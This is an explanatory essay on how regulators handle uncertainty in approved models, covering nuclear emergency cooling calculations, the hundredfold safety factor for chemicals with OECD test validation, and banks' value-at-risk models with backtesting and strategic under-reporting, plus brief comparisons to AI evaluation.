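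Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay at or below. If the runs are random and independent, the chance that all n of them stay at or below T is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.0485 for 59 runs. The chance that the highest of the 59 results is above T is therefore about 95.15%. So the highest result covers at least 95% of possible outcomes, with at least 95% confidence. With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, just too low.

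The argument is the same as for the rule for tests without failures. That rule uses the equation to find the failure rate from a known number of trials, while this calculation sets the rate at 5% and solves for the number of runs.

The result does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the temperature distribution, so it suits a slow and complicated code. It adds some pessimism, because the highest of 59 runs covers 98.3% of outcomes on average (59/60). An applicant that wants a steadier estimate can do 93 runs and use the second highest. Bounding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together takes 124 runs.

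An applicant can also misuse the method by drawing another 59 runs when the first 59 give a temperature above the limit, then reporting only the better set. One set has a 4.85% chance of falling entirely at or below T. The chance that at least one of two sets does so is about 9.5%, so the confidence drops to about 90.5%. To prevent this, the applicant has to fix the number of runs beforehand and report every set.

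The guarantee also covers only the outcomes that the code would produce if run indefinitely with those input ranges. Suppose the highest of 59 runs is 2,050°F, but the code omits an effect that adds 200 degrees in a real reactor. The true figure is then 2,250°F, which is above the limit. A thousand more runs would not close the gap, because repetition reduces noise but not bias. Only comparison with experiments can reveal the missing effect.

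### The 2% power allowance

The fixed factors in Appendix K were challenged too, starting with the assumption of 102% power. Operators calculate a plant's power mainly from the flow and temperature of the water that feeds the steam generators, and flow is hard to measure. In the late 1990s Caldon, an instrument maker, offered a more accurate flow meter, and operators questioned why they still had to allow a full 2% for measurement error.

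The NRC noted that the record of the 1974 rulemaking did not appear to explain the 2% figure, in a passage quoted in *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The original wording said that the 2% allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error". The NRC observed that this suggested the allowance also covered something else, and asked the public what else it should consider.

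The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let plants either keep the 2% margin or use a smaller one if they showed that it covered the error of their instruments. A plant that shows its error is at most 0.6% can raise its licensed power by about 1.4% and still analyse the accident at the same absolute power as before, because 1.014 × 1.006 is about 1.02. Travers, in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"*, recommended the change to the commissioners because it would make small but profitable power increases easier. *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000), by the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes the change as a reduction in conservatism.

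The change was well founded for meter error, since a plant can check a meter against a known flow. But in the current text of the rule, the 2% is there "to allow for instrumentation error", and the words "such uncertainties as" no longer appear. If the original figure was partly a reserve against effects that nobody had listed, a plant that cuts it gives up that reserve, and no measurement of flow can show how much protection it gave. Fixed allowances generally have this problem when nobody recorded the reasons for them, because nobody can tell later which part is surplus.

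Such power increases have since become routine. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that new NRC hearing procedures put them on the fastest track, along with other simple or narrow cases.

### An error in the approved codes

Uranium dioxide fuel conducts heat less well as it is used. The centre of a used pellet therefore runs hotter, so the fuel holds more heat when an accident begins, and that heat flows into the cladding. Appendix K requires applicants to calculate conductivity "as a function of burn-up and temperature", where burnup is the amount of energy the fuel has already delivered. Yet in 2009 the NRC warned plants that older fuel codes it had approved left out the effect of burnup, which measurements on instrumented fuel in a Norwegian test reactor had shown to be real. A 2011 notice addressed the realistic cooling calculations that used results from such codes.

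The error shows the limit of the 59-run rule in practice, because every run used the same fuel model and so started with fuel that was too cool. Appendix K calculations had other pessimistic assumptions that could offset some of the error. Realistic calculations deliberately remove most of those assumptions, so less is left to offset a mistake that goes unnoticed.

The NRC already had a procedure for such cases. Under section 50.46, a plant's operator must estimate the effect of every error in its evaluation model and, at least once a year, report any that affect the calculated peak temperature. If that temperature changes by more than 50°F, the operator must report the change within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the corrected result breaks one of the limits, the operator must propose immediate steps to comply.

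The 50°F threshold applies to the sum of the sizes of all changes, whether they raise or lower the peak temperature. If one correction raises the peak by 30°F and another lowers it by 30°F, the net change is zero, but the total is 60°F and the plant must report within 30 days. This prevents a plant from offsetting one correction with another, and it lets the regulator see how unreliable the model is even when the final answer has barely changed.

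Plants that used the affected methods estimated the temperature increase and reported it, and fuel suppliers added the missing effect to their codes. Some plants offset the increase by assuming lower local power in well-used fuel, which produces less heat anyway. The correction took years, and the plants kept operating during that time.

The NRC also does not always require an immediate fix for a known error. Some older models use a heat-transfer formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, that can overstate cooling under certain conditions. Appendix K bars models approved after October 1988 from using it under those conditions. The NRC lets older models keep it because it considered them conservative overall, but only until changes or corrections reduce their calculated peak temperature by at least 50°F.

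### Limits are harder to correct than codes

The duty to report covers errors in the model but not in the acceptance criteria, which the regime has been much slower to correct. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria because research had found further ways cladding becomes brittle during an accident. For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in normal use and can then turn brittle before oxidation reaches the 17% limit, so a plant could calculate its oxidation perfectly and comply, yet still have brittle cladding.

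In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (McCree, 2016), NRC staff asked the commissioners in March 2016 to publish a final rule. The commissioners returned the draft to the staff in April 2024 without adopting it.

An outside petition proposed a different change, which would replace the limits on temperature and oxidation with a limit on the share of fuel rods that burst, set at 1% in small breaks and 10% in large ones, the NRC explains. A burst rod releases radioactive material, so this criterion is arguably closer to the harm the public cares about. The NRC rejected the petition in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025). As of July 2026, both 1974 limits were still in force.

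### Why a disputed method could serve

The hearings did not produce agreement among the experts, but the AEC had a physical model from which both sides could tell which assumptions were pessimistic. More decay heat or less water makes the cladding hotter. A regulator who knows the direction of an error can choose assumptions that err on the side of safety without knowing the error's size. AI evaluators also know the direction, since better elicitation tends to raise a model's score. But they have no counterpart to the assumption that all the water is lost, because nobody can say what the best possible elicitation would achieve.

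Independent experiments then showed whether the assumptions were pessimistic enough. Governments paid for the big test facilities, so the evidence did not come only from companies with plants to license. A test from 1978 can still expose a fault in a new simulation code, because water and zirconium behave the same way today. Evaluators can learn much less about a new generation of AI models from results on the previous one.

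The duty to report errors made it safer to accept a method that was probably wrong somewhere. It works because a reactor licence can be amended and a plant can lower its power while engineers redo the analysis. Somebody also has to find the error. Researchers found the conductivity problem because they kept measuring fuel long after the NRC had approved the codes.

None of this justifies the AEC's timing. It approved the method in 1974, but LOFT produced the first evidence that the margin was real only at the end of 1978, after the NRC had replaced the AEC. If the early tests had shown that the margin was not real, dozens of plants would already have been running on the basis of a calculation that understated the danger.

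### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to change how it approves methods. An executive order of May 2025 had told the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, and the NRC described the result as removing "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* also returns to the cladding research, but puts it in a new voluntary section, 50.46a, so plants could keep the 1974 limits.

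The larger change concerns the safety calculations in a plant's licensing documents. At present, a plant can generally change an element of a method without NRC approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and can adopt a different method only if the NRC has already approved it for the intended use. Under the proposal, the NRC could instead approve a plant's programme for verifying and validating models and quantifying their uncertainty. The plant could then change a method covered by the programme without further approval if the new method met the programme's criteria. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages plants from adopting better codes because each improvement can require a licence amendment.

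The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) generally supports the package but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses. It interprets the new route as being for low- or medium-risk models, so the emergency cooling calculation may not qualify. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for late November 2026, but it had also scheduled the proposal for April.

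The NRC and its advisory committee disagree about who would benefit. The NRC expects the change to be particularly useful for new types of reactor, whose developers could update their methods as operating data arrived. The committee thinks the change would appeal to suppliers of existing reactors, who have decades of test data to validate a model. It thinks developers of new designs may struggle to use the change because they lack such data.

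## Chemicals and the hundredfold safety factor

Toxicologists have less to guide them than reactor regulators, who could use physics to choose pessimistic assumptions. Nobody can ethically find a harmful dose by giving a chemical to people, so for most chemicals, regulators start from a dose that did no visible harm to animals and divide it by 100. The factor of 100 began as a convention in the 1950s, and scientists only later collected most of the data to check it.

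### From a rat to a safe dose

In a long-term study, groups of rats eat feed with different concentrations of a chemical. Toxicologists look for the highest dose at which they see no harm, the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Suppose 3,000 mg of the chemical per kg of feed harms the rats but 1,000 mg does not. If nobody recorded how much the rats ate, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) estimates the daily dose by multiplying the concentration by 0.05 (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, 2026). The NOAEL is then 50 mg per kg of body weight per day.

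Dividing by 10 for differences between species, and by another 10 for differences between people, gives 0.5 mg/kg per day. This is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life "without appreciable risk". It comes to 35 mg a day for a 70 kg adult and 6 mg for a 12 kg toddler.

Regulators apply further factors when the data are weaker. For example, EFSA would normally divide by another 2 if the study lasted only 90 days. Such additions are common. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* counts 34 Japanese limits based on animal studies, and its figures show a total factor of 1,000 for 21 of them and 100 for only eight.

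A NOAEL may still cause harm that the study failed to detect. If none of 50 rats shows an effect, the true rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, and with 10 rats it could be 26%. Small studies miss more harm, so they tend to produce higher NOAELs, and the factor of 100 does not correct for this. EFSA therefore prefers the benchmark dose. Analysts fit a curve to the results at all doses, estimate the dose that causes a small, specified effect, and start from the lower confidence limit of that estimate. A small study then usually gives a lower starting dose, which gives companies an incentive to run better studies.

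### Where the 100 came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the hundredfold factor in 1954 to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and possible interactions between the many chemicals in food. An international expert committee on food additives endorsed it in 1957, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces this history and describes the choice of 100 as arbitrary.

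The explanation for the factor of 100 later changed, but the number did not. By the early 1980s toxicologists were treating it as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences between people, which left no allowance for interactions. In the 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each ten into a factor for toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical) and a factor for toxicodynamics (how strongly the tissues respond). The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a version with 4 × 2.5 for species and about 3.16 × 3.16 for people. Renwick acknowledged that his limited data would support a factor of 10 for species differences in toxicokinetics alone. He fitted the parts to a total of 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

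The split did make each part testable and replaceable. If measurements show that the species factor for toxicokinetics should be 2 instead of 4 for one chemical, the total falls to 50 and the acceptable intake in the example doubles to 1 mg/kg. If the measured factor is 8, the total rises to 200 and the intake halves to 0.25 mg/kg. An applicant with good data can therefore argue for a factor other than the default, but it has little reason to pay for data that it expects to raise the factor. Martin and colleagues want defaults pessimistic enough to make better data worth collecting, and think the current defaults are not pessimistic enough.

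### Testing each factor of ten

A study of 61 cancer drugs compared the dose that killed 10% of animals with the highest dose that patients tolerated. The animal dose was more than 10 times the human dose for 37% of the drugs in mice, 19% in rats and 3% in dogs. Cancer drugs are a poor guide to traces of pesticide in food, because doctors usually inject them, for short periods, into patients who are already very ill. But body size alone accounts for much of the difference. Small animals process many chemicals faster for their weight, and under the usual scaling rule the typical gap is about 7-fold for mice and 4-fold for rats. A factor of 10 therefore leaves a factor of only 1.4 for mice, or 2.5 for rats, to cover everything else.

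Renwick and a colleague used data on several dozen drugs and other compounds to estimate that the second factor of ten, which covers differences among people, would fail to cover 162 people per million if sensitivity follows a single smooth distribution. Genetic differences can break that assumption. Some people have a poorly working version of a liver enzyme called CYP2D6, and protecting 99% of them could take a factor of 52 for toxicokinetics alone, where the default is 3.16. Drugs also had a half-life more than 3.2 times the adult average in about a quarter of full-term infants under two months old, but in no older children.

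### Is it too strict?

Some critics argue that multiplying two cautious factors of ten gives an excessively cautious factor of 100. Suppose each ten covers 95% of chemicals, and the two ratios are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1. On a logarithmic scale, each ten is then 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Multiplying the tens doubles the distance from the median but increases the standard deviation only by a factor of √2, so the factor of 100 is 2.33 standard deviations above the median and covers 99% of chemicals.

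The median of 1 is the weak point. If the typical mouse tolerates seven times the human dose per kilogram, as the scaling rule suggests, coverage falls to about 91% with the same spread. Martin and colleagues calculated from measured distributions that a factor of 100 would be too small for 15–20% of chemicals when the starting point is a rat study. Other analyses put the share from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending largely on the distributions they assumed.

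EFSA still says that uncertainty factors tend to be conservative. Bennekou and colleagues keep the factor of 100 because it is used worldwide and changing it would need international agreement, but they recommend that an international expert group re-examine its basis. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* rejects the charge that such factors are arbitrary, arguing that nobody should demand more precision than a subject allows. That is a fair defence of using a round number, but it doesn't show that 100 is large enough.

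### Stating the level of protection

Nobody can settle whether a factor of 100 is too strict without a target, and regulators never defined "appreciable risk" numerically. WHO's *Guidance document on evaluating and expressing uncertainty in hazard characterization* (2017) sets out a method that requires a numerical target. The user chooses the size of the effect, the share of people who may suffer it, and the confidence required. *APROBA-Plus* describes a tool that is based on this method and lets users set the level of conservatism beforehand.

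*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* calculates a limit for PCE, a dry-cleaning solvent. The calculation starts from 3.6 parts per million (ppm) in a study of exposed workers, so it needs no factor for differences between species. Dividing by 9.7, the central estimate of the gap between a typical person and the most sensitive 1%, gives 0.37 ppm. That figure is as likely to be too high as too low. To reach 95% confidence, the calculation allows for an error of up to 1.89 times in the starting point and 4.3 times in the estimate of human variability. Assuming these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 4.9, which lowers the limit to 0.08 ppm. Protecting all but 1 person in 1,000 requires a limit of 0.02 ppm.

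The traditional factor of ten for human differences would have given 0.36 ppm, almost the same as the central estimate. For this solvent, dividing by ten therefore gives only about even odds that no more than 1% of people are affected. A regulator who wants 95% confidence has to divide by about 47 for the 1% target, or by about 157 for the 1-in-1,000 target.

These figures still depend on the assumed distributions. Some researchers have proposed a target risk of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, but Martin and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate a risk that small with meaningful certainty, because models that fit the same animal data equally well give very different estimates at low doses. Explicit calculations are at least easier to correct, and WHO's 2017 edition fixes a calculation error in the first edition.

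### Mixtures, untested effects and children

Others think the factor protects too little. In 1981 an international committee on pesticide residues decided not to change its method to account for mixtures, partly because the possible combinations were unlimited and data were scarce. European scientific advisers later argued that chemicals that act differently pose negligible combined risk if each stays within its intended level of protection. Martin and colleagues reply that small risks add up. If 100 chemicals each independently affect 0.01% of people, together they affect about 1%. If the 100 chemicals instead act like doses of the same substance, and each is at one-hundredth of its NOAEL, together they amount to one full NOAEL. Few people are likely to consume that many chemicals at their limits, but nobody knows most people's total exposure. Martin and colleagues suggest an extra default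 margin until better data exist.

A NOAEL also covers only the effects that researchers looked for. Routine long-term studies do not dose very young animals, and researchers cannot predict harm to a developing child from adult rats. Regulators can add a factor for missing studies, but EFSA sets no default value for it and relies on expert judgement.

The US Congress did set a default for pesticides. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires an extra tenfold margin for infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. In the rat example, the limit would fall to 0.05 mg/kg, or 0.6 mg a day for a toddler. The Act also requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider the combined effects of pesticides that cause harm in the same way, which partly answers the objection about mixtures.

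Children are not always more sensitive than adults. In one review of cancer studies in rodents, younger animals were more susceptible in 37% of studies and older ones in 53%. The Act accounts for this by requiring data to justify a smaller margin. But an extra tenfold margin protects against an untested effect only if that effect begins at a dose at least a tenth of that which causes the effects already found, and nobody can tell whether it does without the missing study.

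### How a test method wins approval

None of these factors helps if the test is unreliable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the standard methods for testing chemicals. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), known as Guidance Document 34, describes how to validate a new method.

A test's developer first defines its purpose, including the regulatory question it should help answer and the kinds of chemical it suits. The developer's laboratory then checks that it can repeat its own results. Other laboratories follow the same written protocol, often on coded samples so that staff do not know which chemical they are testing. To judge relevance, the organisers compare the results with the known effects of reference chemicals. Independent experts review the evidence before the OECD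 adopts a Test Guideline. This process is more demanding than the European Code's standard of reproducibility.

A good test method can still fail when a second laboratory tries it. *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025) describes a US project to validate a cell test for chemicals that act like oestrogen. The project ran from 2004 to 2011 and cost over $4 million. The organisers stopped it because a relatively minor difference in procedure kept laboratories from reproducing one another's results. Harrill, an EPA scientist, puts the average cost of a validation study at $300,000–500,000 and says that funding is hard to find. She is helping to revise Guidance Document 34 so that developers and regulators can check whether a method is ready before they pay for a large trial.

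### Mutual acceptance of data

Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed an OECD Test Guideline and OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, so a company can run a study once and submit it in many countries. According to ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal-protection groups, OECD has developed more than 160 methods, and the system covers all 38 members and some other countries.

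The agreement requires countries to accept the data, but they can draw different conclusions from it. One industry body's default factor for differences among people is 5, while German agencies have proposed 25. With the species factor held at 10, the same rat study would give a limit of 1 mg/kg under the first and 0.2 mg/kg under the second. A country can also require tests that others do not. But it cannot reject a study just because it no longer trusts the approved method, so any weakness in a guideline affects every country that uses it until the OECD changes the text.

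### Replacing an imperfect mouse test

In testing for skin sensitisation, the process by which a chemical makes someone allergic to it, the reference method is itself doubtful. For years regulators relied on the local lymph node assay, in which researchers apply a chemical to the ears of mice and measure how fast cells multiply in nearby lymph nodes. OECD's Guideline 497, first adopted in 2021, allows companies to use a combination of non-animal tests instead.

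Its simplest approach uses three tests, each for a different step towards an allergy. One measures whether the chemical binds to fragments of protein, another whether it activates skin cells, and the last whether it activates immune cells. A laboratory runs two of the tests and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it runs the third and takes the majority result. Results too close to a cut-off can make the outcome inconclusive.

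The guideline compares this approach with mouse and human data using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sensitisers that a test detects and the share of non-sensitisers that it clears. The combined tests scored 84% against the mouse test and 88% against human results. The mouse test scored only 58% against human results, because it detected 94% of sensitisers but cleared 22% of non-sensitisers. The human data included very few non-sensitisers, so the 22% is a rough figure.

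If the mouse test had been the only reference, a more accurate method could have scored lower than a less accurate one. Suppose 80 of 100 chemicals sensitise people and 20 do not. With the error rates above, the mouse test would misclassify about 20 of the 100. A perfect new test would disagree with the mouse test on all of those and appear only about 80% accurate, while a test that made the same errors as the mouse test would score 100%.

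OECD's experts could detect this problem because earlier researchers had tested chemicals on volunteers' skin. Even so, the use of human data was among the most controversial subjects when OECD drafted Guidance Document 34. People who compare a new AI evaluation with an older one face the same problem, but they usually have no independent results to show which is right.

The set of approved methods keeps growing. OECD updated Guideline 497 in June 2025 and, according to ICAPO (2026), has since added two methods to a related guideline on skin sensitisation.

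### US agencies move away from animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and eventually other drugs. The same month, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much US medical research, announced that it would prioritize methods based on human biology. In December the FDA issued draft guidance on reducing long toxicity studies in monkeys for some antibodies.

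These policies mainly concern medicines and research funding, and they do not by themselves validate any replacement for animal studies. The National Institutes of Health is building a network to validate replacements, and Harrill's group is sharing its readiness criteria with that network. A company may still have to run an animal study on a chemical if another country requires one.

Tests on human cells would also change the hundredfold calculation. Regulators would no longer need the factor for differences between species, but they would need a new one for the difference between cells in a dish and a whole person. Scientists checked the old factor by comparing animals with people, and those comparisons provide little evidence about how large the new factor should be.

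## Banks and their approved risk models

Chemical companies have to test their products by methods that regulators have standardised, but since the late 1990s supervisors have let banks measure the risk of their trading with their own computer models, once approved. The result determines how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks generally find it more expensive than borrowing, so a low risk estimate saves a bank money.

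### The 1996 rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from major economies, agrees on standards that its members write into national rules. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explains how banks could use their own models for market risk, the risk of loss from changes in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices and commodity prices.

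The models calculate value at risk (VaR), which for this rule is the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. Suppose a bank applies the market movements of each of the past 500 days to the shares and bonds it holds today, and finds that it would have lost more than $6 million on five of those days, or 1% of them. Its one-day VaR is then $6 million. To convert this to ten days, banks commonly multiply by the square root of ten, which gives about $19 million.

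The bank must hold at least three times its average VaR over the past 60 trading days, or about $57 million if the figure has been steady. If yesterday's VaR alone is higher than that, the bank must hold yesterday's figure instead.

The conversion to ten days is an approximation. It works if daily results are independent and equally variable, but *Eine empirische Analyse der Skalierung von Value-at-Risk Schaetzungen* (2022) notes that studies repeatedly find differences between scaled and direct estimates.

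To get its risk model approved, a bank needs a conceptually sound model, regular stress tests, independent reviews and a risk unit separate from its traders. It also has to use the model in its own daily risk management, so a bank that understates its risk to its supervisor may also mislead its managers. This gives it some reason to be accurate.

### Why three?

Many banks objected to the multiplier, and some argued that their models were precise enough without it. The Committee replied that large price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that volatility can change abruptly, and that models miss exceptional events and trading within the day. It also wanted enough capital to cover losses that build up over a long bad period. These reasons support a multiplier above one, but not the specific choice of three.

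In *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, Hendricks and Hirtle (1997) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York defended multiplying VaR by three to set capital requirements. Even with a perfect model, a bank that held only its ten-day VaR as capital would expect to lose more than that about once every four years. Supervisors could have asked for a 99.999% estimate instead, but losses that rare leave almost no data for checking a model, so the estimate would have looked more precise than it was. Hendricks and Hirtle report that comparisons with actual trading results, and banks' own stress tests, supported a factor of three.

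Gerhard Stahl gave a mathematical justification only afterwards, in 1997. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) summarises his argument, which uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a standard deviation σ, the chance of a result at least k standard deviations from the mean is no more than 1/k². Setting 1/k² to 0.01 gives k = 10, so if the average daily result is zero, the 99% VaR can't be more than 10σ. A bank that assumes a normal distribution estimates it at 2.33σ, so the true figure could be up to 4.3 times as high.

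If gains and losses are also symmetrical, at most half of the probability is on the loss side. Then 1/(2k²) = 0.01, k is about 7.07, and the ratio falls to about 3.04. A multiplier of three therefore covers almost any error in the shape of a symmetrical distribution.

The multiplier depends on what is assumed about the distribution. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, assume that it has a single peak, which lowers the multiplier to 2.83 even without symmetry. They compared their bound with the daily share returns of 1,748 companies, in over ten million overlapping periods, and the observed VaR never exceeded it. However, they tested individual shares, while banks hold complicated portfolios that include options.

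All these calculations assume that the standard deviation is known. If a model estimates it from a calm year and volatility then triples, the increase uses up the whole factor of three and leaves no margin for large movements that the normal curve misses. Stahl's argument therefore handles a wrongly shaped curve well but does not address a bank's underestimate of the standard deviation.

### Counting the bad days

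Supervisors check the models by backtesting, or comparing a model's past estimates with what happened. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) counts exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its one-day VaR. A correct 99% model should have about 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days. Banks repeat the count every quarter, using the most recent year of data.

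A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and keeps its multiplier of 3. Five exceptions put it in the yellow zone and normally raise the multiplier to 3.4. Each further exception raises it again, to 3.85 at nine. Ten or more put the bank in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4.

The Committee calculated how often models of different quality would fall in each zone. If days are independent, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. A correct model has four or fewer exceptions with a probability of 89.22%, and nine or fewer with a probability of 99.97%, so it falls in the yellow zone 10.75% of the time, or about one year in nine. A model that really covers only 97% of days averages 7.5 exceptions a year, but it falls in the green zone 12.8% of the time.

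| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off could both clear nearly all good models and catch nearly all bad ones. In the yellow zone, a bank that wants to avoid the higher multiplier has to show that its model is sound. It might do this by showing that one unexpected bout of volatility caused all the exceptions. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic.

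The test also checks a slightly different figure from the one used to set capital. Capital depends on ten-day losses, but a year contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, too few for a useful test. Actual trading results include fees, which can hide losses, and trades made during the day, which the model does not cover.

### What a low estimate costs the bank

The Committee set the yellow-zone increases to bring a poor model roughly back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so restoring the standard means raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4. The increase therefore mostly corrects the model's underestimate and adds little penalty.

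Suppose trading results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports 12% less risk than it should, so that its model covers 98% of days. Using the Committee's probabilities, its multiplier would average about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an accurate model. The bank would still hold about 4% less capital on average (0.88 × 3.32 is about 2.92). Larger underestimates reduce capital further because the multiplier is capped at 4. A bank that reported half its true risk would hold a third less capital than an honest one with a multiplier of 3, unless its supervisor withdrew the model. The threat of withdrawal is therefore a more important deterrent than the multiplier.

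As the rule was taking effect, Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998) argued in *The Cost of Conservatism* that most methods then in use underestimated VaR, and warned that banks might avoid better ones because the rule rewarded low estimates. A fixed multiplier adds to the problem because a bank whose model already allows for extreme price movements has to multiply that allowance by three as well.

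The Committee did use a larger multiplier in one area to encourage banks to improve their models and provide better evidence for them. Its first rules allowed models to cover specific risk, which concerns the issuer of a particular share or bond, but many models left out sudden events such as default. According to *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, a factor of four applied to specific risk until the bank could show that its methods captured such events. The factor could then fall to three.

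### The record before and during the crisis

Early evidence seemed to contradict the warning. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. They expected 74 exceptions and found two, so these banks had reported far too much risk. One explanation is that a bank with plenty of capital would rather hold extra capital than explain exceptions to its supervisor.

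Then markets became much more volatile. UBS reported 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, and Deutsche Bank reported 35 in 2008. If days were independent, a correct model would have about a 0.03% chance of producing ten or more exceptions in a year. But days were not independent, because one change in market conditions could produce exceptions for weeks, as the Committee had foreseen in 1996. That explains the exceptions, but the capital requirements were still inadequate. The Committee acknowledged in 2009 that losses in most banks' trading books had been significantly higher than the minimum capital its market-risk rules required.

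The backtests detected the failure late. A model fitted to the past year's data can do very well in backtests at the end of a calm period, when it is least able to predict losses in the next crisis. The multiplier also rose only after the losses had begun, so banks needed more capital just as it became hard to raise.

### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. Much of the risk came from a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank began using a new model at the end of that month. The office's VaR fell by half overnight, from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back under the limit.

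The traders then made the portfolio much larger. Its positions were so big that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio.

The new model relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made volatility look about half as large as it was. The Senate investigators found that the bank had told its main regulator about the model change, and that the regulator had not questioned it at the time.

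The bank used this VaR figure, calculated at a 95% confidence level, for internal limits and public reports. The capital rule used a different figure. The case shows how one change to a method can allow more risk when managers want a lower figure. It does not prove that anyone introduced the error deliberately, but staff had little reason to look for mistakes in a model that helped them stay within their limit.

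### Evidence of strategic under-reporting

To test whether banks understate risk by accident or deliberately, researchers have looked at whether they report less risk when they have more to gain from it. Banks that are short of capital benefit most from a low estimate. In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In the first draft (2014), they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in equity tripled the number of exceptions.

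Falling capital and bad models could have a common cause, such as a market crisis. Begley and colleagues therefore also tested their explanation at a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and the results supported it. Under-reporting was worst when the financial system was under stress, so supervisors had the least reliable figures when they most needed good ones. This pattern is consistent with the Canadian results, which cover strong banks in mostly calm markets.

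Banks can use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower defaults. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, looked at loans that several banks had made jointly. The banks' estimates should have been similar because they were lending to the same borrower, but banks with less capital reported lower risk.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks as they moved their loans from the standard rules to their own risk models. They did this in stages from 2007, so at any one time some loans were under each system. Banks systematically underreported risk on the loans under their own models, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the study found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. It also found that banks charged higher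 interest on loans made under the models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier and had not simply made an honest forecasting error.

Together, these studies make it hard to attribute the errors to chance, because honest mistakes should not depend on how much capital a bank has. None of the studies shows what any particular bank intended.

### Changing the measure

In its first fix, in 2009, the Committee added a second VaR, which banks calculated with data from a year of severe market stress. Each VaR had its own multiplier of at least three, so a bank could no longer get a low requirement just because the past year was calm. If the stressed figure in the earlier example is $38 million, twice the ordinary one, the requirement rises from $57 million to $171 million.

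In 2016 the Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital, in a package it revised in 2019. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Under a normal distribution it is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.34σ against 2.33σ), but unlike VaR it depends on how large the worst losses are. A position that earns a small fee in most cases and loses $100 million in 0.8% of them has a 99% VaR of zero, because the loss occurs less than 1% of the time. Its expected shortfall is about $32 million (100 × 0.8/2.5), so the bank has to hold capital against it.

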